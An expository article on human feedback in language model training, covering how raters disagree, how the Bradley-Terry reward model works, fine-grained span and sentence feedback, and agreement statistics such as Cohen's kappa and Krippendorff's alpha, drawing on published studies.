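# Fine-grained human feedback and disagreement between raters in language model training

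## How models are trained on human feedback, and where agreement is assumed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number the system receives for what it does, and the system learns by trial and error to increase it. The reward in a game can be the score, but there is no such number for writing a helpful answer, so people judge the system's outputs and developers derive the reward from those judgements. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the modern form to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed learning from preferences, such as a choice between two behaviours, instead of numerical rewards. Researchers tried it on simulated robots and Atari games before they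 turned to language models. After their initial training, these models merely continue text, and RLHF helps turn them into assistants that follow instructions.

Raters are mostly paid contractors, and there are often few of them. OpenAI hired about 40 to train its InstructGPT models (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). At one stage of a project at Anthropic, roughly 20 raters had produced about 80% of the data (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

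Raters disagree, but standard training merges their choices into one score, as if one person had made them all. Researchers introduced fine-grained feedback, in which raters mark particular sentences or kinds of error, partly because people seemed more likely to agree on these marks than on whole answers.

### From sampled answers to a trained policy

Most published versions of training on human feedback follow a method that OpenAI researchers developed over several papers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it for story continuations and summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) refined it on summaries of Reddit posts, and InstructGPT extended it to many kinds of instructions.

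Developers begin with a pretrained language model, which they have usually also trained to imitate answers written by people. A copy of it becomes the policy, the model that training will change. The developers sample several answers to each prompt, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A rater then says which is best. Stiennon and colleagues showed raters two summaries at a time, while Ziegler and colleagues showed them four. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers and split each ranking into all the pairs it contains, so a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The result is usually a set of preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a judgement of which is better.

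Ziegler and colleagues first asked raters to score answers from 1 to 10. They gave this up because two good raters would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted as the policy changed. Asking raters to compare answers was therefore already a concession to disagreement. Comparisons lose information about how much a rater likes an answer, but raters report them more consistently.

Reinforcement learning requires scoring far more answers than people can read. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes but had at most 60,000 human judgements, so they used a reward model to score answers in place of the raters. The reward model is another copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it to give higher numbers to the answers raters chose than to those they did not choose.

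The policy then practises against the reward model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what raters judged. Ziegler and colleagues show what a policy trained to write cheerful text produced without a safeguard: strings such as "easily easily easily!". The safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The policy maximises

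$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy now writes that answer, $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model. The penalty also preserves some variety in the answers. The method worked well enough to become standard. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

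### How votes become scores

The step from choices to numbers rests on an older statistical tool, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{logistic}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises a loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

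$$\text{loss} = -\log\,\text{logistic}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 70 choose A. Let $d = r_A - r_B$. The average loss on the pair is then $-0.7\log\text{logistic}(d) - 0.3\log\text{logistic}(-d)$. Its slope is $\text{logistic}(d) - 0.7$, so the loss is lowest where $\text{logistic}(d) = 0.7$, at $d = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$.

The formula has no term for which raters chose which answer, so the same gap can describe different kinds of disagreement. A gap of 0.85 fits 100 raters who all find the choice hard and would each pick A seven times in ten. It fits equally well 70 raters who would always pick A and 30 who would always pick B, though those 30 are sure of their choice and are outvoted. An even split gives a gap of zero whether nobody can tell the answers apart or half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

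Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, formally state the underlying assumption that a single reward function determines everyone's choice probabilities. They list differences between raters as one way real data violate it. They also cite a result that types of rater cannot be identified from choices between pairs of answers, only from rankings of three or more. Ouyang and colleagues had such rankings but split them into pairs.

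In practice a pair seldom gets 100 votes. Stiennon and colleagues collected one judgement for most comparisons to get through more material, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same to save money. A single vote for A can't show whether raters would have split, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.69 at a gap of zero to 0.36 at 0.85 and 0.05 at 3. Any limit on the gap has to come from other votes on similar pairs.

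Policy training can then magnify a majority. The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, and A's reward is 0.85 higher, the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ would write them in the ratio 7 to 3, which matches the vote. Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, which makes the ratio $(7/3)^{20}$, or about 23 million to one. Real training can stop well short of this optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues found when they measured the distance on a simpler task, but a 70% majority among raters can still produce a policy that hardly ever writes B.

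*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO), which uses this formula for the ideal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the loss still comes from Bradley-Terry and still penalizes drift from the starting model, so DPO inherits the assumption of one shared preference.

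### Judging an answer whole or in parts

The judgements described so far are holistic feedback, in which a rater gives one judgement on a whole answer or on a pair of whole answers. Fine-grained feedback gives separate judgements on parts of an answer, distinct criteria, or both. Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and how tall it is, and a model replies: "It opened in 1889. Engineers built it for the Paris Olympics. The city is also known for its bakeries." A holistic judgement might be "2 out of 5" or "worse than the other answer". A rater giving fine-grained feedback would mark the second sentence as a factual error (the tower was built for a world's fair) and the third as irrelevant, and note that the height is missing.

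Two raters might compare that reply with one that contains no error but takes three rambling paragraphs to reach the date. If one rater objects most to falsehood and the other to padding, they will choose differently even though both see the same faults. Ziegler and colleagues had this problem when they labelled summaries themselves. They suggested asking raters to describe a problem in a summary instead of picking the best summary, and conjectured that two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still accept that the other has found one. The Fine-Grained RLHF study, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), starts from the same difficulty.

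Holistic comparison has nonetheless remained the norm. Ouyang and colleagues had raters tick boxes for made-up facts or ignored instructions, but they used the ticks to evaluate finished models and trained their reward model only on rankings. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF with material from 2026, still lists fine-grained feedback among the alternatives that researchers have pursued in less detail. He notes that it offers a richer signal but is more complicated to collect.

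### What the early papers measured

Four of the early papers reported how often people made the same choice, and later authors still cite them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), for example, rely on two of them in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* for their estimate that agreement between raters is about 0.6 to 0.7. Outsiders can check little about current systems because, according to Lambert, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it as of 2026.

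| Paper | Material | Choice | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | cheerful continuations; Reddit summaries | best of four | researchers with each other | 62%; 61% |
| | | | researchers with raters | 38%; 46% (main text) or 44%; 38% (appendix) |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | better of two | researchers with raters | 77% |
| | | | researchers with each other | 73% |
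| | | | raters with each other | 72% |
| Bai and colleagues | open-ended conversation | better of two | researchers with raters | about 63% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | instructions of many kinds | ranking of four to nine | training raters with each other | 72.6% |
| | | | other raters with each other | 77.3% |

Ziegler and colleagues report agreement rates inconsistently. In the main text, they say that researchers agreed with raters 38% of the time on continuations and 46% on summaries. In the appendix, they give those two numbers as the agreement between raters, and report 44% and 38% for agreement between researchers and raters. The appendix figures seem more reliable because each has a margin of error. Whichever figures are right, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, far more often than they agreed with the raters they had hired.

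The percentages in the last column depend partly on how many options there were, so they do not show that researchers and raters came to agree much more between 2019 and 2020. Guessing produces 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. The researchers' 60% on four options reflects more real agreement than the 63% of Bai and colleagues on two. On a scale where guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, the first is about 0.47 and the second is 0.26.

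The difficulty of the pairs matters about as much. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters comparing two summaries from the same policy to about 85% for the best raters on easy pairs. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other reached 95%. The calculation also excluded every comparison on which either person had declared indifference, which raises the agreement rate.

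The papers also chose their raters differently. Stiennon and colleagues showed new raters which summary the researchers had picked and why, then kept those who met a threshold for speed and agreement, so their 77% agreement partly reflects that training. Bai and colleagues chose raters for the quality of their writing and let them decide what "helpful" meant. They also suspected that their test examples, about 320 in all, were a poor sample, because the reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set. Ouyang and colleagues screened the raters who produced their training data, partly for agreement with researchers, but a second, unscreened group agreed with each other more often.

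### Two ways of relying too much on consistency

A developer can assume that raters agree when they do not. Wang and colleagues state the usual premise, that human choices are "a noisy representation of underlying truths", which makes a minority vote an error to clean up. Bai and colleagues let raters say how strongly they preferred an answer, then dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, whether mild or strong.

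Some evidence supports the premise. When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common choice of three raters instead of one rater's choice, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if part of the disagreement was carelessness or chance. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so much of what they learned carried over to other people. But both results are averages over all items, and a high average can hide a minority of items on which raters hold clearly opposing judgements. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting several judgements per example could show where raters disagree and where a single model is unlikely to suit them all, and that the average preference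 may be the wrong target for text that mainly affects a minority group.

A developer can also take raters' agreement as proof that they are right. Ziegler and colleagues compared summaries written by people with summaries that copied the first three sentences of the source. A majority of three raters preferred the copied sentences on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The policy learned to copy whole sentences, and did so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The instructions had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a rater can check for copying very quickly. More raters working under the same instructions would probably have confirmed the result. Bai and colleagues saw a smaller case of this when they told raters that lying is not helpful, and raters still often preferred answers with web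 links that did not work.

Stiennon and colleagues, who knew about the copying, defined a good summary by their own judgement and trained raters to match it. Raters then agreed with researchers more often, and the policy's summaries beat the human-written ones without copying wholesale. But the standard was now the opinion of a few researchers, who agreed with one another 73% of the time on the same summaries.

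## Choosing whether raters judge whole answers, sentences or separate criteria

Stiennon and colleagues raised agreement by teaching raters what the researchers considered a good summary. A developer can also ask raters a narrower question. Wu, Hu and colleagues did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* by having raters mark the errors in one answer instead of choosing between several.

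### The errors raters mark

The answers came from a small language model, T5-large, which wrote them from Wikipedia passages in reply to ambiguous factual questions. Fifteen raters from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, did the marking. They saw the question, the passages and a person's own answer to the same question, which served as a reference. For each answer, a rater:

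1. highlights every stretch of text, or span, that contains an error, keeping it as short as possible and limited to one piece of information;
2. gives the span one of five labels: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable from the passages, or incoherent;
3. picks out the passage sentences that hold information the answer should have included, and grades each as a missing answer or as major or minor background;
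4. rewrites the answer with small edits that fix all of these errors.

Wu and colleagues then merged the five labels into two categories. They grouped irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent text together because a rater can spot it without the passages, and they put wrong or unverifiable facts in the other category. Incoherence made up only about 1% of the errors. A third category, missing information, applies to the whole answer. Raters found 75% of answers incomplete.

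A span could carry only one label. If several applied, the rater chose whichever came first in the list above, so a claim that was both off topic and false was marked irrelevant and nobody checked it. This saves work, but the share of factual errors (24% of marked spans) therefore understates how much of the text was false. The rule can also make one disagreement between raters count in both categories. The earlier answer about the Eiffel Tower ended with a remark about the city's bakeries. One rater might mark the remark irrelevant, while another might accept it as background but mark it unverifiable because no passage mentions bakeries. The data would then show a disagreement in each category, even though both raters objected to the same sentence.

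### From spans to units

When Wu and colleagues had two raters mark the same 300 answers, the raters seldom put the boundaries of an error in exactly the same place. The paper gives no figure for this, but Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) measured such agreement on a similar task in *LLMs as Span Annotators*. Seven of them marked errors in the same 12 texts, which language models had written from data such as weather forecasts and football results. Their average agreement was 0.444 on F1, a measure of overlap on which identical marks score 1.

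Raters can agree about an error and still have a low F1 because they mark different amounts of text. Suppose two raters identify the same error in the sentence "Engineers built it for the Paris Olympics." One marks only "Paris Olympics" and the other marks the whole sentence. All 14 characters of the shorter span lie inside the longer one, but they cover only a third of its 42 characters. F1 is the harmonic mean of those two shares, 1 and 1/3, which is 0.5.

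Span annotations also have problems other than their boundaries. Of 108 spans marked by paid raters who had passed a qualification test, Kasner and colleagues judged 49 correct and 31 plainly wrong. In another 17, the rater had found a real problem but put it in the wrong category.

Wu and colleagues split each answer into sentences, and split those at commas and semicolons into sub-sentences. To handle differences in where raters' marked spans began and ended, they counted a whole unit as faulty if a span touched any part of it. In the Eiffel Tower example, both raters would then have marked the same sentence as wrong. Measured this way, two raters agreed for 83% of sub-sentences on whether they contained irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, and for 92% of sentences on whether they contained a factual error. Missing information has no position in the answer, so it had to be judged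 for the answer as a whole, and the raters agreed for 85% of answers on whether anything was missing.

Based on these results, the reward model for relevance scores sub-sentences, the one for facts scores sentences, and the one for completeness scores whole answers. In each case, raters' marks were consistent enough at that unit to train on. But the paper reports agreement for these units only, so it is hard to tell how much of that agreement comes from rounding the marks to whole units. With a larger unit, raters can differ more about where an error is and still count as agreeing, but the policy also gets less information about where it went wrong.

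The reference answer probably also helped raters agree. Raters were told to count background information as necessary only if the reference answer used it, so they did not have to decide how much background a reader would want, which is where tastes are most likely to differ. Wu and colleagues included the reference to allow a fair comparison with models trained on human-written answers. They note that the scheme can work without one, but they did not measure agreement without it. The agreement figure for completeness also needs to be discounted for chance, because two people who each called answers incomplete at random 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of them.

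The other answers, more than 3,000 of them, had one rater each, so any disagreement about them went unrecorded. When preparing the training data, Wu and colleagues also dropped marks that covered fewer than five words of irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, because most of these marks carried little information or came from raters being very careful or strict. This may well have removed noise, but it also favoured lenient raters over strict ones where they differed.

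### Does lower accuracy mean a more subjective judgement?

For comparison, Wu and colleagues asked the same raters for holistic feedback. Each rater saw four answers to a question and compared them in all six pairs, with ties allowed. Raters were asked to consider every error they could find but did not have to mark any. According to the paper, raters agreed less on these pairs than on any of the three error categories, because the errors are defined more concretely. It gives no number to support this.

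It does report how well a reward model learned to predict each kind of judgement:

| Judgement | What the model classifies | Accuracy | Accuracy without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | sub-sentence | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Wrong or unverifiable | sentence | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Missing information | pair of answers | 70.9% | 50% |
| Overall preference | pair of answers | 57.2% | 50% |

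The last column shows the accuracy a model would get by always giving the more common verdict, if the test data had the same proportions as the training data, or by guessing between two answers. The factual model has the highest accuracy but beats this baseline by only about 10 points, while the relevance model beats it by about 17. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all of them involved background information. A rater had either accepted such information or rejected something closely related to the question.

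The completeness and overall preference models are the natural ones to compare because both choose between two answers. Wu and colleagues think the gap between 70.9% and 57.2% supports their intuition that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous and subjective than looking for one kind of fault. This may be true, but the two test sets also differ in ways other than the breadth of the question.

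A program, rather than raters, compared the answers in the completeness pairs, using the raters' corrected answers as a reference. It matched each piece of a corrected answer to the passage sentence it most resembled, measured by word overlap, which gave a set of sentences that a complete answer should draw on. It then did the same for four newly sampled answers and paired them, treating the answer whose set was closer to the corrected one as more complete. This calculation would always give the same result for the same pair, so a reward model can learn to imitate it even if people would disagree about which answer is more complete.

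The preference pairs came from human raters, who are not always consistent. They may also have included more answers of similar quality, which makes the preferred answer harder for a reward model to predict. The program produced 6,821 training pairs, compared with 14,981 from the raters, perhaps because many sampled answers drew on the same passage sentences and therefore tied.

Holistic choices are not always this hard to predict. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models, which were much larger and trained on far more data, correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose comparisons were in the training data. The 57.2% score could reflect a small reward model and four similar answers from the same policy as much as any subjectivity in the judgement. One could separate these explanations by asking the same raters to compare the same pairs twice, once overall and once for completeness alone,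 but the paper does not include that experiment.

### Which criteria gain from smaller units

Wu and colleagues cite research on summaries as part of the case for finer feedback. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of scoring the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles for faithfulness, meaning whether a summary states only what its source supports. Three raters either scored each whole summary on a scale or judged whether each clause was faithful, in which case the summary's score was the share of faithful clauses. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between raters was 14.0 points when they scored whole summaries and 7.8 when they judged clauses.

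This is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and one rater rejects the third and seventh while another rejects the eleventh and fifteenth. Both give it 90 out of 100, so the spread is zero even though they disagree about every error. Averaging also shrinks random mistakes: if they are independent, an average over 20 clauses varies about 4.5 times less than a verdict on one. Krishna and colleagues needed steady totals to rank summarisation systems, but training a reward model on individual sentences requires raters to agree on which sentences are wrong. For the largest drop in spread, from 18.5 to 6.8 on the stories, the raters were also different people, since the whole-summary scores came from an earlier project.

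Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, examined agreement on individual sentences and on criteria other than faithfulness. They used 100 questions from real patients, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians acted as raters, with three assigned to each answer. They rated every answer once as a whole and once by judging up to six of its sentences, each highlighted in context. They assessed whether the answer was medically correct, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether it communicated risks.

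The table shows their agreement on Randolph's kappa, the scale used above for the early papers, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing evenly among the options and 1 is perfect agreement. It gives two figures for sentences because Bologna and colleagues scored them both individually and after combining them into a yes or no for the whole answer. When combined, an answer counts as incorrect if any sentence is incorrect, and as relevant if any sentence is relevant.

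| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentences (two ways of scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90; 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32; 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43; 0.27 |

Smaller units helped raters agree on correctness but made them disagree much more about relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that this is because raters find the evidence for the two judgments in different places. A physician can check the claim that isotretinoin is not an antibiotic against medical knowledge and largely ignore the surrounding sentences. Whether a sentence about the drug's effect on the skin is relevant depends on what the patient wanted to know and what the rest of the answer has already covered. One rater complained that with single sentences "you need to put the highlighted text in context as well". Risk is harder still to judge, because a rater must think of warnings the answer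 should contain, and a missing warning belongs to no particular sentence. The result for risk also depends too much on the scoring method to count as a gain.

On the same scale, Wu and colleagues' 83% agreement for irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent text is 0.66, roughly double the physicians' agreement on the relevance of sentences. The tasks differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that Wu and colleagues' raters could check a reference answer to see whether background belonged, whereas the physicians had to decide for themselves.

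Even the gain in agreement on correctness is open to doubt. Almost all of the sentences were correct, with average scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, so a physician who approved everything would have agreed with colleagues nearly all the time. Randolph's kappa does not adjust for this. Physicians' answers scored 0.99 for correctness when raters judged sentences but only 0.78 when they judged whole answers. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked these answers down for being short. Raters may instead have seen omissions as making an answer less correct, in which case sentence ratings increased agreement by leaving omissions out of the judgment. Raters who judge single sentences can also miss an error that appears only when two sentences are read together, such as conflicting doses.

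Physicians rated six questions and answers again at the end of the study, which gives a hint of how consistent each physician was. They repeated their own rating less often when judging sentences than when judging whole answers for correctness (86% against 97%) and relevance (64% against 86%), but more often for risk (67% against 47%). None of these differences was statistically significant. Still, physicians changed their risk rating of the same whole answer more than half the time, so disagreement between them on these ratings is unlikely to reflect settled opinions.

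Separating criteria without shrinking the unit does not guarantee agreement either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present software for AI evaluators that scores each criterion separately, along with a set of 100 chatbot conversations for testing it. A language model wrote the conversations, and each came with labels on six criteria that applied to the whole answer. A second labelling of 50 conversations, done without sight of the first labels, matched them to very different degrees:

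| Criterion | Options | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | four levels | 0.870 |
| Satisfaction | four levels | 0.781 |
| Helpfulness | four levels | 0.777 |
| Factual accuracy | yes or no | 0.622 |
| Specificity | four levels | 0.565 |
| Response length | too brief, just right, too verbose | 0.506 |

The agreement scores do not show that people agree more about naturalness than about facts. The first labels came from the artificial construction of the data, so the scores do not compare two people's judgments. The calculation also favours the criteria with four levels, because a disagreement of one level counts only a ninth as much as a disagreement between the two ends of the scale, while every disagreement on a yes-or-no question counts in full.

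The reasons for the mismatches are more useful than the ranking. On factual accuracy, the two labellings usually differed over whether a borderline omission counted as a factual error. On length, they differed mainly over the line between "too brief" and "just right". A criterion can sound objective and still leave such a boundary open. The same problem appeared when Rao and Callison-Burch compared an AI evaluator with people grading chemistry exams. Agreement was 0.93 on whether a student had mentioned a higher core charge, but -0.39, worse than chance, on whether an explanation deserved partial credit. Each figure is based on only 32 student answers, but the gap is wide.

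So judging a smaller unit seems to help when raters can find the evidence within it and have something definite to check it against. Judgements of faithfulness meet both conditions if raters have the source. Judgements of relevance can meet them if the instructions specify what a reader needs, as they did for Wu and colleagues, but then agreement between raters partly reflects the instructions.

### Choices in designing a scheme

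Each unit that raters judge should be small enough to hold only one claim. Krishna and colleagues found that sentences in their summaries often held several claims, so they split the sentences further. Bologna and colleagues kept to sentences because rating every number or medical term would have cost too much. The unit can also vary by criterion. For clinical answers, Bologna and colleagues recommend judging correctness by sentence and relevance on the whole answer. Omissions need a separate question because raters cannot highlight missing text. Wu and colleagues asked raters to pick the missing facts out of the source, which at least gives each omission a location that two raters can compare.

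**Number of criteria.** More categories give the policy more information about what went wrong, but they also give raters more ways to disagree about the same fault. In an older study of propaganda that Kasner and colleagues used, experts chose among 18 persuasion techniques and reached only 0.31 on gamma, a measure of span agreement that corrects for chance and gives credit for near misses. Kasner and colleagues reached 0.40 with six categories on easier texts. Rare or easily confused categories may be worth merging. Separate criteria do not settle which fault is worse, so someone still has to decide how much each criterion counts. In Wu and colleagues' study, the researchers decided this.

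If raters must choose between two answers, a random guess looks the same as a preference. Letting them declare a tie avoids this, but the developer must then decide what to do with the ties. Wu and colleagues left them out of the preference model's training data. Assuming raters judged all six pairs for every training question, about one pair in eight was a tie. Ties can be much more common when raters judge a single criterion. When the same raters later compared answers from two trained policies, they declared a tie on 45% of pairs for overall quality and on 71% for completeness. Dropping the completeness ties would discard most of those comparisons, along with the information that raters found the answers equally complete.

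A rating scheme should keep "cannot tell" separate from "no difference". Rao and Callison-Burch let an AI evaluator reply that it cannot assess a criterion. The developer then chooses whether to leave that criterion out of the score or count it as failed or partly met. Wu and colleagues had a label for facts that the passages could not confirm, but they merged it with falsehoods. Merging them works if the policy should use only the passages, but on open questions it would teach the policy to avoid true statements that a rater could not check. Finer scales may not be worth having. Bologna and colleagues merged "agree" with "partially agree" because the distinction added little besides variation.

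Wu and colleagues report that fine-grained feedback and pairwise comparison each took about 6 minutes and an average of $1.65 per example, and conclude that fine-grained feedback costs no more. But in those 6 minutes, a rater either marked and corrected one answer or compared four answers in six pairs. Fine-grained feedback therefore gave more detail on about a quarter as many answers. Bologna and colleagues had physicians rate the same answers both whole and sentence by sentence, and judging six sentences took nearly twice as long as judging the whole answer (460 seconds against 239).

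Rating only a sample of the text saves effort and can still give similar scores. In Bologna and colleagues' study, scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from six. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between ratings of half of each summary and ratings of the full summary. This saving applies to scoring a whole answer, but a reward model that learns from individual sentences loses a training example for every sentence that raters skip.

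The budget should also cover a second rating of some answers. At Wu and colleagues' rates, rating 300 answers a second time takes about 30 hours and costs about $500. Ratings of this small sample showed that raters could agree on which sentence was wrong but disagree about where the error began.

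## Selecting raters and measuring how far they agree

Wu and colleagues selected the raters behind these agreement figures through a trial task of five questions, each with passages and a model's answer to mark. They read about 70 submissions themselves and kept the 15 people whose marking they considered good. During the project, they monitored the incoming data and sent these raters feedback.

### What screening removes

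A rater who skims the passages adds disagreement that doesn't reflect a difference of opinion. Suppose two raters would always give the same yes-or-no judgement when paying attention, but each guesses on a random tenth of the items. Both pay attention on 81% of items and agree by chance on about half of the rest, so they agree on about 90% of items instead of 100%. Screening raters can recover much of the lost agreement.

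An applicant who does badly on a trial task may have carelessly missed a wrong date, or may have read every word and marked a sentence as irrelevant that the researchers would have accepted as background. If the researchers keep only the people whose marks match their own, they reject both applicants. Feedback during the project also both corrects slips and teaches raters the researchers' standard. So the 83% agreement on irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent text shows how consistently 15 people applied a standard that the researchers had selected them for and then taught them.

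This is what a developer who has settled on that standard needs to know, but it is little evidence of whether other people would mark the same sentences. About 70 people did the trial task before any selection, so their agreement could have provided some evidence, but the paper doesn't report it. Screening also doesn't necessarily raise agreement. Ouyang and colleagues' unscreened raters agreed with each other slightly more often than their screened ones.

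*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a small test at Baichuan AI, a Chinese developer, that compared trained employees with members of the general public. The employees were highly educated and had gone through several rounds of training in this work. For each of 209 prompts, both groups saw two answers from a 2023 model and said which was better or whether they were equally good. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of items and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine items. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred one answer and the other rated them equally good.

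Leaving out ties raised the match to 77% and the opposite verdicts to 6.5%. These don't add up to 100%, so the calculation must still include items that one group called a tie. Among items where both groups named a winner, they would have named the same one about 92% of the time (77 out of 83.5). Staff and outsiders mostly disagreed about whether to call a tie. This result is reassuring about hiring outsiders for this kind of material, which included general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. But many such questions have a correct answer, so the result may not carry over to requests for advice or to political questions, where training might matter more.

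### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who judge at random will still agree some of the time, and they agree more often if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Cohen's kappa has the same scale as Randolph's kappa, used above for the physicians. It calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, whereas Randolph's assumes an even guess among the options. Cohen's method gives the 62.5% mentioned earlier ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$).

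Wu and colleagues report raw agreement only, but their label counts allow an estimate of kappa:

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Labelled faulty | Chance agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unverifiable | 92% | 32% | 57% | 0.82 |
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 83% | 48% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Missing information | 85% | 75% | 62.5% | 0.60 |

Completeness drops from second place to last. The last two columns were calculated from the published counts and are not results from the paper. They assume that both raters used the labels equally often and that the shares in the training data also hold for the 300 answers that two people marked. The count for irrelevant text leaves out the very short marks that the researchers dropped.

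The share of sentences with factual errors is the least certain. Raters did not check text for factual errors once they had marked it irrelevant, so Wu and colleagues left sentences whose only fault was irrelevance out of this count. The 92% may include those sentences. If so, factual errors were rarer than 32% and chance agreement was higher. If the omitted sentences were as numerous as the 5,011 that remain, kappa would be 0.70. Factual errors would still rank first by kappa unless there were about 11,800 sentences in all, which is a lot for roughly 2,800 short answers.

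The order of the other two, completeness and relevance, is less certain. With 300 answers, the 85% agreement on completeness has a margin of error of about 4 points, so its kappa could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.71. It would be fair to say that raters agree on completeness no better than on relevance, although the raw percentages don't show this.

Kappa depends on how common a label is as well as on how accurate the raters are, which makes it harder to compare across criteria. If two raters each get 10% of yes-or-no judgements wrong, independently of one another, they agree on 82% of sentences, however many contain an error. Their kappa is 0.64 if half of the sentences contain an error, but 0.25 if only 5% do, even though the raters are equally accurate in both cases. A low kappa on a rare error may therefore reflect its rarity more than the raters' performance, so it is best to report raw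 agreement and label frequencies as well.

Cohen's kappa is made for two people who judge the same items. Most projects look different, with many raters who each see a small part of the data, and with three judgements on one item and five on the next. That calls for Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{expected disagreement}}$$

Observed disagreement is the average difference between judgements of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two judgements in the data, whichever items they belong to. The developer chooses how to measure difference, either by counting any mismatch between categories such as error types or by squaring the distance between scores on a scale. Krippendorff's alpha can use every item with at least two judgements, whoever made them.

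### How filtering produces agreement

Some developers go further than choosing raters and also choose among the judgements. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how the chipmaker NVIDIA built an open dataset this way. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. The measure of agreement was a kappa that again counts wide gaps far more heavily than narrow ones. (Wang and colleagues chose kappa over alpha because the same group of raters seldom judged the same set of items. This is an odd reason, since alpha copes with exactly that.)

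| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 |
| After changes to the process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 |
| After dropping contested answers | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 |

Part of the first increase in agreement may be real, because NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as whether coherence takes earlier turns of a conversation into account. But they also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others, and where an answer had up to five judgements, they kept only the three that agreed most. For the last row, they also dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, they excluded about half of all judgements. The published figures do not show how much of the increase came from clearer instructions and how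 much from removing judgements.

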